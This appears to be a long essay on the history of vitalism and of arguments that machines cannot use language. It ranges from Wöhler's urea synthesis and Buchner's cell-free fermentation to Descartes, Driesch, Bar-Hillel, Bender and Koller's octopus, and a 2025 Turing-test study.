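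The skeptics had some grounds in 1961, because the structure of DNA suggested how a cell could copy a molecule but not how that molecule could direct the growth of a body. Elsasser thought the chromosomes could not hold enough information for the task. Bronowski replied that nobody could calculate this while biologists knew so little about how the parts of a complex molecule constrain one another. He expected them to find those constraints through ordinary chemistry.

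### Machines and cells that people have built

Physical self-reproduction is easier when the parts can already do more. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson built simple systems from prepared units that could join into copies of an existing arrangement. RepRap, a 3D printer introduced in the 2000s, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the new printer. As of 2025, no machine could turn raw materials into a complete working copy of itself without human help.

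Biologists have come closer by starting with living cells. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised the genome of a bacterium and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which grew and divided under the new genome's control. By 2016 the team had produced a version with only 473 genes. In von Neumann's terms, the researchers made the description, and an existing cell provided the first constructor, copier and controller.

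Other groups are trying to assemble a cell from separate molecules inside a fatty membrane. They have made capsules that produce proteins, copy DNA or divide, but as of 2025 nobody had combined these abilities in a cell that could rebuild all its own machinery and keep reproducing. Ribosomes, which build proteins, are particularly difficult to make, and researchers usually extract them from living bacteria. But bacteria make new ribosomes by ordinary chemistry. Anyone who argues that an assembled cell could never do the same would have to explain why it matters whether the cell came from a parent or a laboratory.

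## How vitalism actually declined

Historians now agree that the synthesis of urea in 1828 had little effect on vitalism, although chemistry textbooks often date the end of vitalism to it. The German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, which chemists had previously obtained only from animals, out of two simpler chemicals. In the usual story, chemists had believed that only a vital force could produce the compounds found in living bodies, until this experiment proved them wrong. If that were true, the decline of vitalism would be a clear case of refutation by construction. But Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, traced the story through letters, lectures and textbooks and found no published version of it from before the 1840s.

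### The urea legend

Wöhler made urea by accident. In 1824 he noticed white crystals among the products of an experiment with ammonia and cyanogen, a compound of carbon and nitrogen. He got the same crystals whenever he tried to make ammonium cyanate from cyanic acid and ammonia. As a salt, ammonium cyanate should have released ammonia when treated with a base and cyanic acid when treated with an acid, but the crystals released neither. In 1828 he identified them as urea and showed that urea contains the same elements as ammonium cyanate in the same proportions. Both have one carbon atom, one oxygen, two nitrogens and four hydrogens, but the atoms are joined differently.

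Chemists at the time were most struck by this last result, that two different substances could have the same composition. Wöhler boasted in a letter to his former teacher Berzelius that he could make urea "without need of a kidney", and his paper described the artificial production of an animal substance from inorganic ones. But the paper does not mention a vital force. In the letter he even noted that a romantic philosopher of nature could say that something organic had survived in the cyanic acid and ammonia, since chemists made both from material that had once been alive. Berzelius replied with jokes about winning immortality through urine, and remarked that it was odd that the character of the salt had disappeared. Ramberg also reports that none of the 43 known letters between Wöhler and Liebig from 1829 to 1833 that mention urea refers to the synthesis.

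The physiologist Johannes Müller accepted that Wöhler had made urea, but doubted that urea was a true organic compound. *Metaphysics, Function and the Engineering of Life* (Bognon-Küss, Chen and Wolfe, 2018) explains that vitalists argued it was merely an excretion, somewhere between the organic and the inorganic. This is an early case of reclassification, in which people decide that a thing never required life after somebody has made or done it without life. The vitalists' argument was at least partly reasonable, because chemists had no settled definition of an organic substance. Wöhler had already made oxalic acid, which occurs in rhubarb, in 1824, and hardly anyone treated that as evidence against vitalism, perhaps because oxalic acid behaves so much like an inorganic acid.

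Berzelius's beliefs are less clear. In 1836 he denied a vital force, in a passage that Bechtel and Richardson quote. A year later, the third edition of his textbook introduced organic chemistry with 26 pages on the difference between the living and lifeless worlds. There he described a vital force lying "entirely outside of the inorganic elements", and mentioned neither Wöhler nor urea.

The two texts fit together fairly well, given the exception Berzelius made for organic form. The textbook compares the living body to a factory in which chemical processes take place, and the vital force would account for the factory itself rather than the processes. The fit is imperfect because the textbook also has the elements obeying different laws in organic compounds. Alan Rocke, a historian of chemistry, doubts that Berzelius's physiology was vitalist at all in the usual sense. Still, the factory comparison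 would explain why Berzelius left urea out, since making one of the factory's products does not show how to build the factory. Others made the same distinction between "organic" substances, which a laboratory might produce, and "organized" bodies such as plants and animals, which it could not.

The earliest known published version of the legend is in the 1843 and 1847 volumes of Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry. Kopp, who probably heard the story from Wöhler or Liebig, wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic compounds. Later authors added the claim that he had destroyed the grounds for believing in a vital force. Hermann Kolbe, a former student of Wöhler's, put a longer version at the front of his 1854 textbook, and other textbook writers followed him. By 1931 a popular history described Wöhler making attempt after attempt to discredit the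 vital force. Ramberg examined 33 American textbooks published between 1922 and 1996 and found that 30 mention the synthesis. He thinks the story lasted because it gave organic chemists a founding hero and a founding date, and gave German chemists a German hero.

Even if every word of the legend were true, it would not refute vitalism as a whole. Making an organic compound in a flask disproves the claim that only a vital force can make one, but it does not rule out a vital force that does something else. Ramberg also mentions Rocke's suggestion that chemists said so little about vitalism in 1828 because they had already abandoned it. That may be right about the making of simple compounds, but it is hard to reconcile with Berzelius's textbook or with Liebig's appeal to a vital force in 1842.

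### Fermentation with and without living yeast

Fermentation gave vitalists a much better case than urea did, because experiments supported them for nearly forty years. In the 1830s three researchers, including the German physiologist Theodor Schwann, reported almost simultaneously that yeast consists of living cells. The cells appeared to carry out fermentation, in which sugar turns into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation*, the German chemist Buchner (1907) recalls how badly the leading chemists took this. Berzelius called it a scientific-poetic fiction. In 1839 Liebig and Wöhler published a satire in which tiny creatures swallowed sugar, passed alcohol from the gut and released carbon dioxide from the urinary organs.

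The chemists were scornful because fermentation breaks a substance down, and they regarded decomposition as the easiest kind of process for chemistry to explain. Berzelius proposed that yeast was a catalyst, causing the reaction merely by its presence, as finely divided platinum breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Liebig thought the yeast was itself decaying and passed the disturbance on to the sugar. It was also possible to believe that yeast was alive without accepting vitalism. Schwann held that a cell is just a special environment in which ordinary matter occurs in unusual concentrations.

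According to Bechtel and Richardson, Louis Pasteur showed in 1858 that fermentation occurs only where there are living cells, and that the cells ferment only when they lack oxygen. He found no support for the chemists' view that some agent inside the cell caused fermentation, and he concluded that it was a "vital action". Two years later he was more cautious. He considered whether yeast might produce a substance that acts on sugar and then disappears, and wrote that he neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

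Moritz Traube, a wine merchant who did research in Berlin, had proposed such a substance in 1858. This was a reasonable guess, because chemists had already extracted substances of this kind, now called enzymes, from living things. One from germinating barley turns starch into sugar, and another from gastric juice digests protein. But nobody could get a fermenting enzyme out of yeast. In 1846 a Berlin researcher named Lüdersdorff had crushed yeast with a glass roller, which took an hour for each gram. When he added sugar, no gas appeared. Marcellin Berthelot, Pasteur and several others later tried and also failed. The botanist Carl Naegeli concluded that the living substance of the cell must cause fermentation directly.

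Eduard Buchner and his brother Hans, a bacteriologist, thought earlier methods of opening yeast cells had been too slow or too harsh, and wanted a quick one that avoided heat and strong solvents. Eduard ground yeast with quartz sand and a powdery rock called diatomite, which burst the cells within a few minutes, and then squeezed the paste in a hydraulic press. A kilogram of yeast yielded half a litre of clear yellow-brown juice. When he dissolved sugar in the juice at body temperature, bubbles appeared in about a quarter of an hour. The juice produced alcohol and carbon dioxide in the same proportions as living yeast. He published the result in 1897.

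A vitalist could reply that the juice still contained something alive, and much of Buchner's lecture answers this.

- A few whole cells had got through the press. But ten times as many cells, placed in concentrated sugar solution, produced no visible fermentation.
- The juice might have contained living fragments of cells. But toluene, which stops living yeast from fermenting, did not stop the juice, and fragments without a membrane should have been easier to poison than whole cells.
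- Buchner dried the juice to a solid, and also turned it into a powder with alcohol and ether. Both dissolved in water and fermented sugar again.
- After careful drying and hours of heating at 110°C, whole yeast could no longer grow, but it still fermented sugar.

Buchner named the active substance zymase. He found that the juice soon loses its power, partly because it contains another enzyme that digests protein. This may be why Lüdersdorff's hour of rolling produced nothing. Half a century of failed extractions was evidence only about the methods people had tried, though it had seemed to confirm that fermentation needs a living cell.

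Buchner said that "nobody is ultimately the loser" in the dispute between Pasteur and the chemists, which was generous but accurate. Pasteur was right that fermentation in nature depends on living yeast, because the yeast makes the enzyme, but he was wrong to treat the process as inseparable from life. The chemists were right that a chemical causes fermentation, but they had spent years denying that yeast was alive. Buchner also admitted that he had explained little. In 1907 nobody had yet purified an enzyme, and zymase was beginning to look like at least two enzymes and a helper substance.

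Driesch gave his Gifford Lectures in the same year. Buchner's discovery did little to weaken his argument, because Driesch could accept that an enzyme turns sugar into alcohol and still ask what puts the parts of an embryo in the right places.

### What Kelvin said was beyond science

The physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, wrote in 1892 that the influence of life on matter is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered ...". Silvanus Thompson's biography, *Life of Lord Kelvin*, shows that this comes from a discussion of the second law of thermodynamics, which Kelvin had helped to establish, although it reads like a verdict on biology when quoted alone.

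Kelvin's version of the second law of thermodynamics held that it is impossible "by means of inanimate material agency" to obtain mechanical work by cooling a body below the temperature of its surroundings. The word "inanimate" left open whether living things could do so. In an 1852 paper, *On a Universal Tendency in Nature*, he wrote that lifeless processes cannot restore lost mechanical energy without at least an equal loss elsewhere, and that living matter "probably never" does so. He returned to the question in the 1892 passage. In the sentence before the famous one, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he allowed that an animal might conceivably use the heat of its surroundings as a source of work.

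Kelvin left the gap because he understood the law to rest on the chance motions of enormous numbers of atoms, and he did not believe that chance governed human free will or the growth of generations of plants from one seed. His statement therefore partly marks where a physical law had been shown to hold, and "hitherto entered on" restricts it to the science of his day. But in the same passage he also made a claim of "never", writing that life's power to direct particles is infinitely different from "any possible result of the fortuitous concourse of atoms".

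Unlike older vitalists, Kelvin insisted that food and respiration supply all the body's heat and that no vital principle adds energy. He thought life only directs the energy already there, much as Driesch's entelechy was supposed to do.

In May 1903 Kelvin told an audience in London that biologists were returning to a vital principle. He said the only alternative to creative power was to believe that atoms could fall together by accident into a crystal, a sprig of moss, a microbe or an animal. The next day he wrote to *The Times* to withdraw the crystal example. The correction was right, but it weakens his argument, because a crystal is highly ordered even though nothing directs its assembly, so order alone does not show that something directed it. Natural selection is another alternative to blind accident, and the botanist William Thiselton-Dyer complained that Kelvin had wiped out everything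 Darwin had won. The zoologist Ray Lankester denied that any modern biologist was moving towards a vital principle, although Driesch was doing so.

### The philosophers' case against entelechy

The logical empiricists, a group of philosophers active from the 1920s, held that a scientific concept must have consequences that people can check. Several of them took Driesch seriously enough to argue with him. Chen (2019) reconstructs their case in *Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism*.

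Driesch once defended entelechy to Rudolf Carnap by comparing it to magnetism, which is also invisible and inferred from its effects. Carnap replied that physicists had given laws for magnetism as well as a name. For example, a magnetised needle hung by its middle will turn so that one end points north. Driesch had given no such law for entelechy. Carl Hempel made the same point about fields in physics. Nobody can see a field, but the laws governing its effects on bodies yield predictions, and Hempel could find no such laws for entelechy.

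The physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank described what Driesch would have had to provide, such as a rule stating how much of a dividing egg an experimenter can remove without preventing the growth of a whole animal. This seems a fair demand, because although Driesch knew that some pieces of an embryo fail to develop, nothing in the idea of entelechy would have led him to expect it. Frank did not object to talk of purposes as such. A physicist may say that heavy bodies strive towards the centre of the earth, because mechanics specifies how they move and what will stop them.

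Frank also noticed the gap in Driesch's proof by elimination, that his list of physical explanations might be incomplete.

Bechtel and Richardson think the complaint that vitalism was untestable has little historical credibility, since Pasteur and Driesch were accomplished experimenters who tested their views. Driesch's attack on the mosaic theory was indeed testable, and the tests supported him. But the philosophers who made the complaint also have a point, because they were objecting to the vitalist theory he proposed instead.

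The logical empiricists rejected vitalism for different reasons from the ones biologists and philosophers usually give now. Chen quotes the philosopher David Hull, who wrote in 1981 that vitalism is dead because organisms are "'nothing but' atoms, and that is that". The logical empiricists would not have accepted this. Carnap considered materialism a pseudo-thesis when taken as a doctrine about what ultimately exists. Frank thought it would be scientific to speak of vital laws if the atoms in a living body turned out to violate physical law. The biologist Conrad Waddington similarly asked in 1967 whether it would count as vitalism if biologists found they needed an entity as odd as a quark.

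This difference affects what we can learn from the episode. If vitalism was wrong because only atoms exist, no experiment could have supported it, and we can learn little from its failure about how such arguments turn out. On the logical empiricists' view, vitalism could have succeeded, so its failure is more informative. Chen adds that materialist explanations can fail the same test. A biologist who explains development by a "genetic program" without showing how particular genes produce particular results has only supplied a name, as Driesch did.

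### Organicism

Many biologists who rejected entelechy still thought Driesch had found a real problem. Organicism is the view that life needs no extra force but depends on how its parts are organised, which the parts alone do not explain. In 1933 the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wrote that there is no living substance, because "the characteristic of life is the organization of substances". An organicist can study what vitalists had pointed to, such as how an embryo keeps its proportions or how a body regulates its chemistry, without looking for anything non-material.

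Some of those historians call vitalists had been close to this position all along. Bognon-Küss and colleagues describe a group of physicians in eighteenth-century Montpellier who compared the body to a swarm of bees hanging from a branch. Each bee is alive and clings to its neighbours, and together they behave as a whole. The physicians were interested in how the parts act on one another, and did not propose an immaterial force to hold them together.

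Chen doubts that organicism is much of an improvement. Organisms are organised, but so are many complicated physical and chemical systems. To say what is special about living organisation, an organicist would need laws that apply only to it, and these would be hard to distinguish from the vital laws that Driesch never produced. This is a strong objection to organicism as a theory of what life is, but a weaker one to organicism as a way of choosing research problems. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, himself a logical empiricist, thought biologists could develop explanations in their own terms without deriving them from physics or adopting vitalism.

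Organicism also doesn't imply that machines can't do what organisms do. If the organisation matters and the material is ordinary, someone might in principle build the organisation. An organicist who denies this needs a further argument for why living organisation can't be built.

### Decline without a decisive experiment

Vitalism was a loose family of beliefs, so no single experiment could refute it, and the same person could take the vitalist side on one question and oppose it on another. Liebig ridiculed the idea that living yeast causes fermentation, but three years later he published a book in which he invoked a vital force.

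The claims gave way at different times, and the ones that lasted longest concerned what chemists and biologists could explain least. In the 1850s Kolbe wrote that the wall between organic and inorganic compounds had come down, but that people still thought it impossible to make an organ. Pasteur's claim of a vital action lasted until 1897. After that, vitalists could still point to development, as Driesch did, or to the direction of energy, as Kelvin did. Each explanation left the next problem open. Zymase, for example, accounted for the breakdown of sugar but not for how a cell makes zymase.

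The idea of a machine was changing as well. Descartes had clockwork in mind. In 1907 Buchner described cells as chemical factories, with separate workshops for different products and enzymes as the overseers. By 1948 von Neumann had described a machine that both follows and copies a stored description. Physicists had also given up the nineteenth-century belief that every natural phenomenon reduces to the laws of mechanics. The mechanism that prevailed in biology therefore differed somewhat from the one vitalists had attacked, and some of what they said about clocks and pumps is still true.

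Each addition to the meaning of "machine" had to pass tests of its own. A vitalist might otherwise object that mechanism could never be proved wrong, because the word could stretch to cover whatever organisms turn out to be. Buchner could store his enzyme as a dry powder and show that it worked, and catalysts, chemical gradients and coded instructions all operate outside living things too. Entelechy, by contrast, could not be tested apart from the facts it was supposed to explain.

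Vitalism declined without anyone having made an organism. In the eighteenth century John Needham heated meat broth in closed vessels, and microbes still appeared. When Lazzaro Spallanzani heated broth for longer, none appeared. Pasteur later showed that heated organic matter stays sterile unless something contaminates it, and vitalists took this as evidence that living things differ in kind from lifeless ones. Kelvin declared it true "through all space and through all time" that life comes only from life. In 1966, before anyone had synthesised even a bacterium's genome, Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that only cranks would go on believing in vitalism.

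## Arguments that machines cannot use language

Descartes considered animals machines, but he thought conversation would always expose a machine that imitated a person. Hans Driesch agreed in 1908. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a similar argument about translation in 1960, and "Climbing towards NLU" made one about programs trained on text in 2020. All four ruled out behaviour that anyone could check for, and machines now do much of it.

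### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like human beings and copied our actions as closely as possible. He gave two tests for telling them apart from people.

Descartes's first test for telling a machine from a human was language. He accepted that a machine could utter words, and even words that suited what someone did to it, such as asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place and crying out in pain if you touched it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human beings can. His second test was general competence. He argued that a machine might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but would fail at others and so reveal that it did not act from understanding.

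Both tests rest on Descartes's premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason works on every occasion. If that were true, his conclusion would follow easily. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one string in a billion made sense, a machine would need 10²¹ arrangements to answer them all.

Descartes's premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action is false even for clockwork. In the 1640s Blaise Pascal built a machine that added numbers with toothed wheels. It could add any of the ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers with only a wheel for each digit and a mechanism for carrying. Descartes could have replied that addition is a single action. Still, a machine that follows a procedure can give far more correct responses than it has parts, so he needed a reason to think that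 no procedure could produce conversation, and he did not give one.

Descartes was also slightly more careful than people often suppose, since he called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life. He used "morally certain" to mean sure enough to act on, even though it could conceivably be false. His second test is therefore closer to a very confident prediction than to a proof. The prediction still holds, since nobody has built a machine that copes with everything an ordinary person deals with in a day, from dressing a child to mending a tap.

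### Driesch and the phonograph

By Driesch's time there was a talking machine, the phonograph, whose output depended on its past because it played back what it had recorded. In the second volume of his Gifford Lectures, *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, Driesch (1908) asked whether human action could be explained in the same way. He defined an action as a movement that depends on the individual's experience, meaning their whole history of stimuli and the effects of those stimuli.

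Driesch found two differences between a person and a phonograph. The first is that a phonograph gives back the combinations it received, while a person breaks experience into elements and combines them in new ways. He remarked that the comparison would be exact if all human speech were like reciting a poem learnt by heart. The second is that a phonograph both takes in and gives out vibrations of the air, while a person takes in sensations and produces movements.

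His main example was a conversation in which two friends meet in the street and one says, "my brother is seriously ill". If the brother is in America, the other friend may talk about how hard it will be for him to come home. If the first friend had said "mother" instead, and she lived in the same town, the other might have offered to help. The two sentences sound almost alike, but the replies have little in common. If both friends also speak French and German, the first could give the news about his brother in either language, with entirely different sounds, and get the same reply.

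A tiny change in the stimulus can change the whole response, while a complete change in the stimulus can leave the response the same. Driesch inferred that the response depends on the stimulus as a whole rather than on each part separately. He called this "individuality of correspondence" and made it part of his third proof of vitalism. He named the agent that directs action the "psychoid" and distinguished it from the entelechy that forms the body.

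His wording is less firm than his conclusion. He wrote that it would be "very difficult, if not impossible, to imagine a machine" that responded to wholes in this way. After adding the dependence on experience, he told his audience that he could not imagine such a machine and supposed that they could not either. Much of his evidence that no such machine is possible was that he could not imagine one, although a year earlier he had refused to count mere improbability as proof.

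Responding to wholes is easy for a machine. A combination lock responds to the whole combination rather than to each digit separately, since it opens only when every digit is correct. A multilingual index can list the same page for "brother", "frère" and "Bruder". Turning one kind of event into another is also ordinary for a machine, since a thermostat responds to warmth by moving a switch.

Driesch's better argument started from his understanding of a machine as parts arranged for a special purpose. He thought an arrangement produced by accidental outside events would contradict that concept, yet whether a child ends up speaking English, German or French depends only on what people around it speak. Gruner (2017), in *Hans Driesch Re-visited After a Century*, finds the same idea of a fixed arrangement in one of Driesch's later books. Gruner, a computer scientist, points out that a Turing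 machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a memory, so its next step can depend on what happened to it before. He fairly adds that Driesch was writing before Turing.

Memory alone would not have satisfied Driesch, because a phonograph has it too. Training supplies what he thought was missing. The same network will produce German or French depending on which language engineers train it on, and it can produce sentences that were not in the training text. Driesch also thought it "absolutely impossible" that a prepared receiver in the brain could explain how someone recognises the same dog from the side and from behind. Photo software trained on many pictures now recognises individual pets from different angles.

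### The box in the pen

The first researchers on machine translation had no methods for training computers to translate, and they expected to write the dictionaries and rules themselves. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, became its best-known critic. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) observed that translating a novel well takes imagination and some creative ability. *Time*'s Science column reported that he had given up hope for literature and was aiming at technical prose. The magazine said machines had so far translated only a few words of "artificial baby talk".

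Six years later, Bar-Hillel (1960) extended his doubts to ordinary sentences in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. His example was a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and the story ends with John very happy.

Bar-Hillel gave the example of a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. A human reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice, because the reader knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. This information is not in the story or in a dictionary, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the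 right meaning.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, had suggested that a program could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they use what they already know. He also showed that noting which words occur together is not enough, since a program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

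Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

This is a weak reason, as Bar-Hillel partly saw. People do not store all those facts about chairs, but infer them when needed, and a single rule for comparing numbers covers every case. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but still objected that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so when a person would. That was a reasonable description of research in 1960, but it does not justify his use of the word "imaginable".

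He argued more persuasively that early progress could be misleading. Suppose a program starts with tens of thousands of possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence and reduces them to about eighty. That many remain if just four words still have three possible translations each, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The program can seem nearly finished even though those four words may be the ones that need knowledge of the world. He expected the last fifth of the problem to take many times the effort of the rest, and a few per cent never to be solved.

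Bar-Hillel's claims also vary in strength. In the 1960 paper, he wrote mostly about "the foreseeable future" and recommended having human editors correct the output. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that unaided machine translation, even of scientific text, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Just before this, he mentioned the view that the field was stuck unless it radically changed its approach. Oettinger (1963), who also worked on automatic translation, broadly agreed with the critique.

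### How text supplied the knowledge

The radical change was to have programs learn from enormous amounts of text. Researchers had mentioned a learning machine as a possibility by 1952, when such devices were rudimentary. Bar-Hillel did not expect much from statistics. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), which includes his demonstration as an appendix, has a section criticising the "overestimation" of statistics.

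A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a passage, where the correct answer is the word that actually comes next. Nobody programs in the size of a playpen, but people write about toddlers climbing out of pens, sheep crowding into pens, and pens leaking in shirt pockets. A network that has learned which things fit inside which will predict such passages better than one that has not.

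Some invented numbers show how this can settle Bar-Hillel's example. Suppose that 95 per cent of the pens in a body of text are writing pens and 5 per cent are enclosures. Suppose also that one mention of an enclosure in a hundred places a box inside it, against one mention of a writing pen in a hundred thousand. The relative weights are then

enclosure: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

writing pen: 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000095

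The calculation makes the enclosure more than fifty times as likely, even though it is the rarer meaning of "pen". A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but training rewards it for reaching much the same result. It also uses word order, so it can distinguish a pen in an inkstand from an inkstand in a pen.

Weaver's idea therefore worked, but only after the program had learnt from a great deal of other text. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write it down for the machine.

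Today's language models interpret the sentence about the box correctly, but they may have learnt the answer because the sentence is famous. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a better test because it contains many similar problems that are less familiar. In one well-known example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy, just as one word changes the answer in Driesch's example of the brother and mother.

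*To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 blog post about whether programs can learn meaning from text, reports that systems had by then passed 90 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). Years earlier, Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the challenge, was asked what it would mean if a statistical system succeeded, and replied that "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Her reply comes close to deciding in advance that such a success would not count as understanding, but she had a point. Researchers later found patterns in the questions that made them easier than intended, and systems that did well still failed other tests of understanding.

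Translation gives more direct evidence. In 2025 Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who run an annual competition for translation systems, deliberately chose difficult texts and subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For some language pairs, professional annotators rated the best systems at least as highly as a human translation. This refutes the claim that machines would never approach qualified translators. Bar-Hillel's advice about editors has held up better, because people still check machine translations when a mistake would have serious consequences.

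### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought a new argument against programs that learn from text alone. They distinguished form from meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. They argued that a program trained only on expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them.

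They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply vaguely, with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help at all. Searle assumed in his Chinese Room that the machine behaves perfectly, but Bender and Koller expected the octopus's behaviour to eventually reveal that it does not understand.

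The paper therefore contains a claim about meaning and several predictions about behaviour, and evidence against the predictions does not necessarily refute the claim. The general prediction, that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", is hard to refute because a defender can always ask for a more sensitive test. The predictions in the appendices are much more specific.

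Bender and Koller gave two prompts to GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and printed the first five continuations of each. In the first prompt, a man chased by a bear asks a survival expert what to do with some sticks. The continuations included advice to punch the bear and run to the store, to place the sticks over his head, and to strap them to his chest. One was only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". The second prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

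The arithmetic prediction failed within months. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which also learnt by predicting text. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) ran 80 examples on a newer version, which gave fewer bizarre answers than in 2020 but still made subtler errors. Current chatbots handle both prompts easily, but they are weaker evidence against the paper because their developers also train them on human feedback and often on images, which go beyond form.

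*To Dissect an Octopus* defends Bender and Koller by arguing that they meant the bear and the catapult as illustrations rather than tests, and quotes Bender as explaining that the examples were meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input. That is a fair reading of the story, but it does not apply to the sentence about any pure language model, which plainly predicts failure.

The post also questions whether GPT-2's failures ever supported the argument. GPT-2's task was to continue a passage as a web page might, and web pages contain jokes, fiction and mistakes. A model could contain the right answer and still produce something else, because nobody had written the passage to make a correct answer the likely continuation. GPT-3's advice improved when Branwen changed the prompt, which fits this explanation.

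Bender and Koller also considered whether an enormous amount of text might be enough. They argued that it would not be, because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is nearly Descartes's premise, with memorised pairs in place of arrangements of parts, and it fails for the same reason. A program that has learnt a procedure for adding does not need to memorise each sum.

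The claim about meaning is harder to settle. Nothing in the octopus's training would let it pick a coconut out of a row of objects. But useful advice about a catapult may depend more on knowing that coconuts are heavy and that ropes stretch, and people write about such things. Bender and Koller also made a concession that narrows the claim. They had argued that a model trained on Java programs could not learn what the programs do. When colleagues pointed out that published code often includes tests listing inputs and correct outputs, Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret those tests could learn some meaning. Ordinary text is full of similar material, such as questions with answers and recipes with results, so less of it is "form alone" than the argument needs.

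They also left themselves a way to explain success at translation without giving up their conclusion. If programs trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations to learn from, came to translate as well as other programs, this would seem to contradict that conclusion. But they added that it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Bar-Hillel had thought it obvious that translation did require it.

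### Conversation under controlled conditions

The New Atlantis essay *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published before large language models, argued that the characteristic sign of thinking is a responsive answer rather than a correct one. It concluded that no computer had come anywhere near thinking by that standard, and that programmers could not write a program that passed Turing's test. This was a fair description of the programs of the day. Some had fooled people by other means. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, for example, posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, which gave it an excuse for its odd replies.

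Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much better test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people, some students and the rest from an online panel. In each round, an interrogator spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which one was human. Random guessing would pick the program as the human half the time.

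| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a human persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

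When GPT-4.5 was not told to behave like a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators chose it as the human only about 36 per cent of the time. Its ability to answer people was presumably the same with or without those instructions, so the large difference in results probably reflects how human its manner seemed. Descartes's first test required only sensible replies to whatever people said. A chatbot that is too polite and well informed to pass as human can still give those, so it is a counterexample to his claim that no machine could pass this test.

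A five-minute test is too short to refute Bender and Koller's general prediction, which allows a conversation of any length. The result does bear on a challenge that Gruner found in Driesch's later book, in which Driesch invited future engineers to build a machine that could occasionally lie. A program in Turing's game has to pass itself off as a person, and GPT-4.5 did. If lying also requires an intention to deceive, the transcripts alone cannot show whether it lied.

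## Arguments that machines cannot be original or skilled

One objection is that a machine that holds a good conversation might still only be rearranging what people have put into it. People usually trace it to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the passage Turing quotes, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

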